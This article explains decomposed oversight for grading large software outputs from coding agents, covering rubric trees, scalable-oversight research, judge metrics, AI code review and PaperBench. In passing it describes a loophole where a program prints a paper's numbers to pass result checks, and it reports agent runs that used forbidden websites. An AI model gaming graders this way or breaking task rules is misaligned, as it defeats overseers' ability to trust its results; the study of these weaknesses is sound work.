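# Grading large software outputs by decomposed oversight

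## What is decomposed oversight of code?

Decomposed oversight is a way of judging a large piece of work by splitting the judgement into smaller ones and combining their results. In software, judges, who may be people or AI models, answer narrow questions about one requirement, one file or one code change, and a formula turns their answers into a grade, so nobody has to judge the whole program at once. The method matters most for the output of coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps to finish a software task. An agent can deliver a complete application after a few hours of unattended work, and someone then has to judge its quality.

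Suppose a veterinary practice asks an agent to build a web application for client accounts, appointments, reminders and invoices. The agent returns 20,000 lines of code in 150 files, along with a confident summary of what it built. Printed at 50 lines per page, the code would fill 400 pages.

One way to grade a large software output is holistic judgement, in which a grader gives a single verdict on the whole output in one pass. For example, the grader might open an application, book an appointment, skim a few files and give it eight out of ten. If a colleague does the same and gives it five, the two graders have no obvious way to find out where they differ.

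In decomposed oversight, the grader first lists the requirements an application must meet. There might be forty, such as "a client can cancel an appointment up to 24 hours ahead" or "an invoice adds the correct tax". Each is a leaf criterion, a requirement small enough to judge directly, usually as pass or fail. An aggregation rule then combines the verdicts into one grade. If 28 of the forty criteria pass and all count equally, the grade is 70%. The rule can also include a gate, a criterion whose failure fails or caps the whole grade. For example, a gate on privacy would prevent an application that shows every client's address to any visitor from scoring 97.5% because it meets the other 39 requirements.

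In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described asking a single agent for a two-dimensional game maker with a level editor and a playable test mode. The result looked fine when opened, but in play mode the characters appeared and nothing responded to the controls, because the code that defined the characters was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. For a second attempt, one model expanded the same short request into a specification of 16 features over ten rounds of work, and another model graded each round by clicking through the running application. The round on the level editor alone had 27 test criteria. The grading model also scored each round on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and a low score on any of the four failed the round. This time the engineer could play the game.

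The second attempt cost more than 20 times as much. It also differed from the first in its specification, building process and grading, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from splitting the judgement. In early runs, the grader identified real faults but approved the application anyway, until the engineer had revised its instructions several times.

*TestSuiteBench* (2026) suggests that an agent's own tests, though they take less effort to use, are not a reliable check on its code. The benchmark contains 165 open-source applications, each with a detailed specification and, on average, 74 altered copies that each break one requirement. Tests that leading coding agents wrote from the specifications caught fewer than 60% of the altered copies. The agents were better at building the software, and applications they wrote from the same specifications passed 82% of the reference tests.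 Researchers therefore prefer to check whether a program works with hidden tests, which are automated tests that the author of the code never sees.

### What can be split

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, a review of 42 studies of language models as judges in software engineering, describe a judge as a function. Its inputs are a type of evaluation (scoring one item, comparing two or ranking several), the criteria, the item itself and sometimes a reference solution. Its output is a result, with an optional explanation and suggestions. A holistic judgement fills every slot at once, with all the criteria and all 20,000 lines. Decomposed oversight calls the function many times with less in each slot. In simplified notation, the judge J gives verdict number i as

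yᵢ = J(cᵢ, xᵢ),

where cᵢ is one criterion and xᵢ is the code or the running behaviour that bears on it. The aggregation rule A then gives the grade, G = A(y₁, …, yₙ).

Splitting the requirements makes each c smaller. Large specifications usually need several levels of splitting, which a rubric tree provides. For example, "handles appointments" splits into booking, moving and cancelling, and each of those splits further until a judge can check every item on its own.

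Splitting the code makes each x smaller. A judge might get one file, or one diff, meaning the lines that a code change adds and removes. Programming teams already review work this way through pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues inspect before the changes join the main codebase. This kind of review can miss omissions, meaning required behaviour that is missing from the code. If the agent never wrote the veterinary application's reminder feature, no file would contain a wrong line for a reviewer to find. A judge working from the list of requirements would at least look for the reminders.

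The question put to the judge can also be split while the requirement and the code stay the same. "Is cancellation implemented correctly?" becomes three questions: whether the cancel button does anything, whether the application refuses a request made 23 hours ahead, and whether the cancelled slot becomes free again. The Anthropic engineer similarly split a question of taste. A model could not consistently answer "is this design beautiful?", but it could grade a page on originality, technical craft and whether users could find their way around.

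Real grading schemes mix these. They all assume that xᵢ contains everything a judge needs to decide cᵢ, and that the rule A loses nothing important when it combines the verdicts. Researchers had tested both assumptions on quite different material before coding agents existed.

### Where the idea comes from

The wider problem is scalable oversight, which means finding methods that let an overseer with too little time or skill judge work it could not reliably check unaided. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues framed the problem as making good use of limited human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) concerns supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. Grading a 20,000-line application involves both difficulties. A good programmer could check any one function but would not have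 time to check them all, and the vet who ordered the application could not check even one.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a training method in which a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of an AI model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then learns to produce that answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next, harder question, and the cycle repeats.

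The paper's most useful claim for grading is that an overseer need not see the whole work. For example, a person asked about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document may be able to break the question down, without reading the document, until each piece depends on a few isolated facts. The paper also compares two public transport plans by splitting the comparison into usefulness, cost and risks, then splitting each of those again, much like a rubric tree. Somebody still has to make a value judgement about how to weigh cost against usefulness when combining the answers. Choosing fixed weights for a grading formula means making the same judgement in advance.

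The evidence was thin because Christiano and colleagues tested the method on only five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and used a hand-written program instead of a person to split them up. The model learned the tasks with 6,000 to 24,000 calls to that program, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. The team acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split up real tasks.

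Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*) tried decomposed oversight on whole books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages. A language model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. Human labelers judged each summary only against the text the model was working from at that step. Each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if the labelers had read whole books.

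Two people read each of 40 recent books in full and rated the final summaries. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries received six out of seven, a score that human-written summaries also sometimes got, but the model's average was well below the human average. Whole-book summaries were also rated significantly lower than the individual steps, because errors from each level carried upward. Some errors came from splitting the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. With this method, judges can grade pieces of a work they have never read in full, but good marks for the pieces can overstate the quality of the whole.

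The non-profit Ought moved from producing long work to judging it, and in 2020 it reported an experiment on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a full review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a claim tree, with subclaims under the main claim and short quotations under each subclaim, and a different expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each participant saw one step of the tree and estimated how likely that step was to hold. At least four people judged every step. If the judges found any step unlikely, the whole claim counted as false.

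Ought analysed 49 trees. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two-level trees, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. That is very strict, but the result is fragile, because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data and other reasonable settings gave much worse results. In eight of the false claims accepted under one of those settings, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim held that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement, but none connected the excitement to the politics. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic take on history. A missing feature in a program is hard to spot for much the same reason.

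All these projects needed a way to tell whether a judgement split into parts was right. Bowman and colleagues built on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra to design an experiment called sandwiching. The experimenters pick a task that a model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then do the task using the model and some method of oversight, and experts mark the result only at the end. For code, a non-expert with a list of forty criteria would grade the veterinary application, and the experimenters would compare that grade with the findings of senior engineers who had audited it thoroughly.

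Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, using multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of experts. On a set of specialised exam questions, people alone got 57% right, the model alone got 66% at best, and people who could chat with the model got 75%. The estimate for a committee of experts was 90%. On questions about a 5,000-word story, with five minutes to answer, the corresponding figures were 49%, 67% and 77%, compared with about 94% for people with no time limit. Each task had only four participants, after the team excluded one unusually strong participant from each. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which real overseers would not. Even so, on the exam questions where the group's pooled answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time. Some participants came up with decomposition on their own, asking the model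 about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and clearing the conversation in between.

Newer and larger experiments have tested splitting directly, with mixed results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model break hard questions into subtasks, answer each one, and give people the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8. Human accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on long-text comprehension and by 10 on fact-finding questions. It did not rise on three tests of spotting deception, presumably because the subtasks covered the topic of a conversation and not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

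Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used a similar method in a study with 416 raters and 3,957 items. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but human accuracy on the items the model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison was not controlled, but the team's records include one dataset where the model had already filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reading its work and agreeing, which may explain the drop. The drop is a bad result for oversight meant to catch the model's mistakes, even though overall accuracy rose.

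It is still unclear whether most hard work can be split cleanly into parts. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, recalls the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of amateurs, even though strong players coordinated them. The notes leave open whether people can complete every task, however hard, by combining small amounts of ordinary effort, but expect decomposition to help with checking the output of human-level systems even if some tasks can't be done that way. Very little of this research deals with software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports knowing of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code, and of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

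### Measuring a judge

Comparing judges requires a few standard measures, and the veterinary application can supply the numbers. Suppose that hidden tests settle which of the forty requirements really work, and that 30 do and 10 do not. The judge's verdicts fall out like this:

| | Judge passes it | Judge fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement works | 26 | 4 |
| Requirement is broken | 2 | 8 |

Precision is the share of requirements the judge marked as failed that were actually broken. The judge marked 12 as failed and 8 of them were broken, so precision is 8/12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of broken requirements that the judge marked as failed, which is 8 of 10, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73 here. A judge needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

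The judge passed 28 of 40 requirements, for a grade of 70%, while the true figure is 75%. The grade is off by only five percentage points, even though six of the verdicts are wrong, because the errors partly cancel out.

Recall on its own can mislead too. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, hid 11 backdoors in a Python codebase and asked a small model to find them. The model found 6 (54.5%) in ordinary code and 10 (90.9%) when the code followed strict conventions and the model had a documentation tool. With only 11 backdoors, each one changes recall by about nine points. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged every line would score 100%.

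Two measures cover the two kinds of mistake a judge can make. The catch rate is the share of defective work that the judge rejects, which is 80% in the table. The over-rejection rate is the share of acceptable work that it wrongly rejects, which is 4 of 30, or 13%. Using these measures also helps when comparing studies, because some count defective work as positives and others count sound work. Ought counted true claims as positives, so its reported recall of 0.42 is the share of true claims that its judges accepted. By the measures used here, its judges had a catch rate of 96% and an over-rejection rate of 58%.

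Often no hidden tests exist, and the best available check is whether two judges agree. Raw agreement flatters them when most verdicts are the same. In the example, a lazy judge who passed all forty requirements would agree with the tests 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance would produce,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

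The lazy judge's kappa is zero, since chance alone would also produce 75%.

*DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example from AI-generated software. Two test engineers independently passed or failed the same 662 cases and agreed on 611, so p_o is 0.923. One engineer passed 82.6% and the other 82.2%. If both had judged at random at those rates, they would have agreed on a pass 67.9% of the time and on a fail 3.1% of the time, so p_e is 0.710. Kappa is then 0.213/0.290, or 0.734, which means their agreement was a little under three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect.

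A figure like that is a useful yardstick for model judges, because it would be unreasonable to require a model to agree with one engineer much more closely than another engineer does. The engineers also agreed least about failures, where agreement mattered most. One failed 115 cases and the other failed 118, but only 91 cases were on both lists, so each engineer passed about one in five of the cases the other failed. The team reran the disputed cases and settled them in a second round.

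## Why is a large software output hard to check directly?

The test engineers in *DiagEval* sometimes disagreed even though they judged one case at a time. Judging a whole application is harder because there is more code than the available people can read, some faults show up only when a reader compares several files, and readers lose focus as they go. Running tests doesn't require reading the code, but it measures only part of what makes code acceptable.

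### Too much code for too few readers

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough method of reading code, the formal inspection, which Michael Fagan of IBM introduced in 1976. A small team met under a trained moderator, worked through a written checklist and passed code only after someone had verified every correction. Fagan reported that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing began. They were too slow for projects that wanted to move quickly, and most teams now rely on pull requests, which a colleague reads alone and at a convenient time.

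Coding agents have made even this lighter kind of reading hard to sustain. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI, and the engineers reached it in the tenth month. By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

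The company closed the gap mostly with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which human reviewers left written comments also fell, from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved twice as many pull requests without comment.

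These figures cover all pull requests, including those that people wrote, although the company labelled about 90% as AI-authored by the end. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowed for size, the AI-authored ones were just as likely as the others to get a human reviewer. The added volume seems to have made human review less likely for every kind of change, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

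Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But both measures depend on someone noticing a fault soon after it is introduced, so they would miss code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so its experience may not be typical.

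Public projects show a similar pattern, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* analyzes open-source repositories for AI research. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use. That gap disappeared when each contributor had equal weight, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", a heavily automated group, the review rate was below 30%.

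Pull requests written entirely by agents get even less attention. Of the 33,596 studied in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% showed any human participation. Someone may have read a change without leaving a trace, so the share read by a human is probably higher than 16%.

### Faults that lie between files

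More reviewers would not solve the whole problem, because some faults come from how files work together. Suppose one file in the veterinary application cancels appointments by marking them "cancelled", and another sends reminders for every appointment not marked "deleted". Each file looks sensible on its own, but a client who cancels still gets a reminder, and a reviewer will see why only by comparing the two files.

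The number of possible connections between files grows much faster than the code. *n* files form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the application's 150 files form 11,175 pairs, and doubling the number of files roughly quadruples that. The two files in most pairs are unrelated, but the reader has to find out which pairs are connected.

*Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers in 67 countries, most with more than seven years' experience. Of the 1,327 who answered a question about what made it hard to review a pull request that changes several files, only nine reported no significant difficulty. The most common difficulty, reported by 37.7%, was working out the effect of a change across files. One reviewer described the problem as "Getting the whole changeset into my head at once."

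Another 30.9% struggled to decide which files to focus on, and 28.5% had trouble keeping track of how files depended on one another. A diff cannot show omissions, and 21.8% had difficulty checking that a change was complete. Only 2.8% mentioned the limits of their review tools.

A reader who loses track of these connections can raise false alarms as well as miss bugs. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a reader may reach a piece of code long before the file that explains it. Some respondents described writing a comment and discovering a few files later that it no longer applied. About 41% rearranged the files in their heads or with other software, and one said this meant remembering the next three to six items. That might work for a change of ten files, but it would not work for 150.

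The survey measures what developers find difficult, not how many bugs they miss. Rahman and colleagues recruited mainly through public email addresses on 182 open-source projects, and people with strong opinions about review tools may have been more likely to reply.

### Attention thins out

The same team looked for these effects in project histories in *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), which analysed 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving any review comment by about 8.7%. The reduction compounds, so under the team's model the odds for a file in a twelve-file change are about 40% of those for a file in a two-file change.

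It is less clear that this let more bugs through. The team counted a file as having a latent bug, one that reviewers had missed, if the next pull request to touch the file included a bug fix to it. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had latent bugs, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. The overall effect was tiny, with an average position of 8.95 for buggy files and 8.58 for clean ones. Alphabetical order also tends to group files of the same kind, so late files may differ from early ones for reasons unrelated to reviewer fatigue. And a later pull request may fix a bug that the earlier change did not introduce.

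A controlled experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, cited in both of the team's papers, gives more direct evidence. They planted defects in the first and last files of a change and asked 106 developers to review it. The developers were much less likely to find the defect in the last file and spent significantly less time there. This fits the survey responses. One respondent said of long reviews that "by the end you can run out of energy."

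Comments on a file are a poor sign that someone has checked it properly, so a grader can't take a busy discussion as proof that the file is sound. After adjusting for pull request size, files with latent bugs had 17% higher odds of having received a comment than clean files. This is probably because difficult code attracts both bugs and comments.

Splitting work into the smallest possible pieces may not always make it easiest to judge well. Latent bugs were least common in changes of around ten files, with a rate of 35.1% at exactly ten, compared with over 60% for changes of two or three files and over 59% for those of twenty or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may not give a reviewer enough context to judge it. However, the association is weak, and small changes may do different jobs from larger ones.

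### AI judges miss more when there is more to find

AI models' reviews seem to get worse as changes get larger, even though the models don't get tired and can read 20,000 lines in minutes. However, the most striking evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five models on 150 code changes. They made 100 of these by inserting known bugs into short pieces of code, and took the other 50 from real bug-fix pull requests in eight major open-source projects. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on the synthetic changes and 0.066 on the real ones. The team also sorted all 150 by size:

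| Lines in the diff | Number of changes | F1 of Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.657 |
| 10 to 50 | 10 | 0.800 |
| 50 to 150 | 34 | 0.070 |
| 150 to 600 | 14 | 0.043 |

F1 falls about fifteenfold from the group with the smallest diffs to the group with the largest, and the team calls diff size the dominant predictor of performance. But no synthetic change was longer than 40 lines, and every real change the team selected had at least 20. The group with the smallest diffs must therefore be entirely synthetic, and the two groups with the largest diffs entirely real. F1 drops sharply where real changes replace synthetic ones. Among the real changes alone, the drop from 0.070 to 0.043 is small, and it could easily be chance because the group with the largest diffs has only 14 changes.

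Real changes differed from the synthetic ones in more than length. They mixed bug fixes with formatting and reorganised code, and they often touched several files. Kumar's team knew where the synthetic bugs were because it had put them there. For the real changes, it automatically labelled each block of code that a fix removed or changed as the site of a bug, and it acknowledges that some of those edits may have been tidying. The models also appear to have been reviewing the fixes themselves, in which case the labels rewarded them for flagging lines that the change was already repairing.

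As a check, the team also ran two of its models on the Martian Code Review Benchmark, an independent set of 50 real pull requests for which people had selected 136 comments that a good reviewer should make. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of 0.364 there, compared with 0.066 on the team's own real samples. It found 41% of the problems, and about a third of its comments matched one. These results are poor, but much better than the near-total failure that 0.066 implies.

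The scoring is also odd in that reported recall fell when Kumar's team pooled the findings of two models, although adding findings should never reduce the number of bugs found. The team recommends splitting large diffs into smaller chunks as the most valuable improvement, but none of its experiments tries this, so the results are a reason to test splitting but can't show that it works.

*SWR-Bench* (2025) has better labels and shows a clearer pattern. The benchmark has 500 real pull requests that needed changes and 500 that did not, all from popular Python projects, and two people checked the labels on each. One of the better tools compared ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column below shows the average number of issues it found per pull request, calculated as its recall times the number of issues.

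| Issues in the pull request | Pull requests | Recall | Issues found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 | 38% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 139 | 24% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 56 | 16% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 17 | 12% | 0.47 |
| 5 or more | 22 | 9% | at least 0.44 |

The tool found about half an issue per pull request, no matter how many the pull request contained. It made only 1.3 comments per pull request on average, so it probably stopped after one or two. Stopping early does little harm when a change has a single fault, but it is a serious weakness in a tool that judges a large application, which may have dozens.

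The Martian results also fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model than Haiku, made 85 comments and found 22% of the problems, while Haiku made 172 comments and found 41%. The two were about equally precise, so Sonnet missed more problems mainly because it made fewer comments.

Repeated reading helps somewhat. *SWR-Bench* had a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, review each change ten times and merged the reports, which raised recall from 14% to 30%. The model was able to find many of the issues that it missed in a single pass.

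AI reviewers, like human reviewers, have trouble with context. The researchers examined 100 false alarms about how code behaves and attributed 48 of them to the tool ignoring the surrounding code. In one case, the tool warned that an operation might fail if a variable held the wrong type of value, even though another line in the same change guaranteed the right type.

All of these changes are small. The average pull request in *SWR-Bench* touches fewer than seven files and about 180 lines, and the benchmark excludes the largest ones. The veterinary application is more than a hundred times as long. The models tested are also several generations old. Current models would probably score higher, but these studies don't measure how well they review thousands of lines in one pass.

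### Why passing tests does not settle the matter

Tests run the same way every time and don't depend on a reader's concentration. *TestSuiteBench* found that an agent's own tests let some bugs through, but the people who maintain a mature project's code often write very good ones. If those tests pass, reading the code may seem unnecessary.

In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared hidden tests with manual review. It gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent passed hidden tests taken from the original human solutions 38% of the time. METR also reviewed 15 submissions by hand, and none was ready to merge as it stood.

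The test results mostly matched the reviewers' judgments of whether the core functionality worked, which is what tests are meant to check. The reviewers found the core functionality missing or wrong in all 11 submissions that failed the tests and in one of the four that passed. The tests mostly did not detect the other problems. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other code quality problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing submission up to standard, about a third of the time the whole task originally took.

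Four passing submissions is a small sample. If half of all such submissions were fit to merge, four out of four would still be rejected one time in sixteen. METR's own staff reviewed the submissions, and both projects have unusually strict standards. A small internal tool might not need the same documentation.

METR later ran a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that scores solutions with automated tests. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of those, so expert judgement is also a noisy standard.

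METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. Even so, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Many rejections were for code quality, but some solutions that passed the tests had not fixed the issue or had broken other code.

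The gap is not limited to large changes. The original human solutions in this study changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier one. The gap is also not a fixed limit on what AI can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise their work after review. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

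Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict, because their author wrote them to check one particular solution rather than every valid one. When METR gave maintainers solutions that had failed the tests, they found valid ones on only one of 27 issues. But those issues came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests, so the problem is probably worse in unscreened collections.

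The veterinary application has no maintainers and no earlier human solution to supply tests. Someone would have to decide in detail what the application is supposed to do and then write the tests from scratch. Some tests would have to combine features, since booking and cancelling might each work alone but fail together.

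## How does a tree of requirements grade a whole codebase?

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, uses detailed requirements of this kind to grade research software. AI agents rebuild the code behind 20 machine learning papers, and a language model grades each attempt against a rubric tree for that paper, because a human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaf criteria in total.

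### Rebuilding and rerunning a paper

All 20 papers come from one leading conference in 2024, and their topics range from reinforcement learning to probabilistic methods. The agent receives a paper and an addendum of clarifications from the paper's authors. It writes all the code for the paper's experiments from scratch, along with a script called reproduce.sh that runs everything. It never sees the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper which results matter. It may browse the web but may not look at the authors' code. The team searched the agents' logs for forbidden sites and gave a zero to the 10 of 646 runs that had used them.

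When the agent stops, the grading system copies its code to a fresh machine and runs the script there for up to 12 hours. Code that works only on the agent's own machine fails here. The fresh run also helps separate real results from numbers copied from the paper, because the judge considers only result files that the script created or changed during that run. The agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, so most of them probably attempted only a small part of the experiments.

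### Splitting a paper into leaves

The root of each tree is a broad statement, such as that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced. In the tree for a reinforcement learning paper, one path runs from the whole paper to its methods, the model's architecture, and then a component called the encoder. The path ends in a leaf that requires the encoder to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1 and sort it into one of 32 bins. A programmer could check that in a few lines of code.

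The team kept splitting requirements until it estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in less than 15 minutes. It wrote the trees so that meeting all the requirements under a heading also meets the heading, so the judge only has to check the leaves. The smallest tree has 69 leaves, the largest has 1,963, and the average is 416. At 15 minutes each, 416 leaves would take an expert 104 hours, though many leaves take much less time.

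There are three types of leaf, and the judge sees different files for each:

| | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | Whether the source code correctly implements something | Whether running the script carried out a step | Whether the results agree with the paper |
| Number of leaves | 3,674 | 4,076 | 566 |
| Documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
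| The script, reproduce.sh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of the fresh run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result files from the fresh run | No | No | Yes |

For example, one Execution leaf requires that the script tested a forecasting method on every model and dataset in one of the paper's tables and recorded the scores. A related Result Match leaf requires that removing one part of the method made the scores worse in every case.

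Starace and colleagues used all three types of leaf so that an agent gets some credit for writing the code, more for running it, and more again for matching the results. In principle, Result Match leaves would be enough, since a replication that matches all the results has succeeded by definition. But an agent that wrote nearly everything correctly and failed at the last step would then score zero. Code Development leaves could also be enough in principle, since correct code will produce correct results when it runs, but in practice nobody can be sure that code is correct just by reading it.

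Under the split in the table, the judge doesn't see the source code when it marks a Result Match leaf, so a program that just prints the paper's numbers during the fresh run could pass that leaf. It should still fail the Code Development leaves for the same experiment, so it would earn only part of the credit. Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes in trees of this size.

### Judging one leaf

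The judge grades each leaf separately. It gets the paper, the clarifications, the text of the leaf, the requirements above it and just before it in the tree, and the relevant files. It first describes what a correct solution would look like, then compares that with the files and gives a 1 or a 0. The judge for the main results was o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The team chose it after comparing several models with human graders on a separate dataset called JudgeEval.

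If all the code fits into the amount of text the model can read at once, the judge sees all of it. Otherwise the judge ranks the files by relevance to the leaf, using only their names and folders, and sees the ten highest-ranked files, or fewer if those are too long. If the veterinary application's 150 files were too long to read at once, the judge would see at most ten of them for each leaf, and a cancellation rule in a file called "helpers" could easily be left out.

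The judge's instructions make this kind of mistake worse. They tell the judge that it has all the files from the submission and should treat anything missing as a failure. That is sensible when the judge does have all the files, but when it has ten out of 150, it will fail correct work if the ranking step missed the right file.

Showing the judge the requirements above a leaf seems to help. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, tested this on written answers to medical and other questions for which experts had already written criteria. They edited answers that met every criterion so that each broke one or more, then asked two models to name all of the broken criteria and no others. When one criterion was broken, one of the models succeeded 26.8% of the time when it saw each leaf alone and 30.8% when it also saw the path from the root. The path helped in all six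 comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points.

Qian and colleagues also tried using the tree to save work. The model first decided which branches might contain a fault, then checked the leaves only in those branches. This did worse than checking every leaf alone in all six comparisons, and in one, accuracy fell from 23.9% to 16.4%. If the model wrongly clears a branch, it misses every fault inside it. The texts were short, but the same thing could happen with code, where a judge might clear "handles appointments" after a quick look and never reach the rule about cancelling.

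### What the grading costs

Grading one submission with o3-mini cost about $66 at 2025 prices, or roughly 16 cents per leaf. Starace and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. A 12-hour attempt by an agent cost about $400, so grading added about a sixth to that cost.

On average, the judge read about 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) per submission and wrote about 2 million. It read around 120,000 tokens for each leaf because it reads the paper and the files again every time. A tree with twice as many leaves therefore takes about twice as many tokens to grade, even if the code is the same length.

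Starace and colleagues tried to reduce the cost by cutting the tree off at a certain depth. Everything below the cut became one long criterion, which the judge scored between 0 and 1 instead of marking pass or fail. Cutting at the third level made grading ten times cheaper, and the total for the one submission shown stayed close to the full tree's total. They call this result preliminary and also saw cases where the method did badly. A similar total is weak evidence because wrong verdicts can cancel out, as they did in the veterinary example. They still expect rubrics to need less splitting as judges improve.

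The choice of judge also affects the grade, because one model may be stricter than another. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government collection of AI tests, tells users to compare agents only when the same model has judged them.

### From verdicts to a grade

In PaperBench's aggregation rule, each requirement has a weight that reflects its importance compared with its siblings, meaning the other requirements under the same parent. The weight doesn't reflect how hard the requirement is to meet. If a parent has children 1 to *k*, with scores *s* and weights *w*, its score is the weighted mean

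S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Each leaf's score is 1 or 0. The formula scores the leaves' parents, then their parents, and so on up to the root, whose score is the grade.

Suppose that a small application has a tree with three branches:

| Branch | Weight | Leaves | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 2 | Four with equal weights, three pass | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Storage | 1 | Weights 3 and 1, only the heavier passes | 3/4 = 0.75 |
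| Documentation | 1 | One, which fails | 0 |

The grade is (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 2.25/4, or 56.25%.

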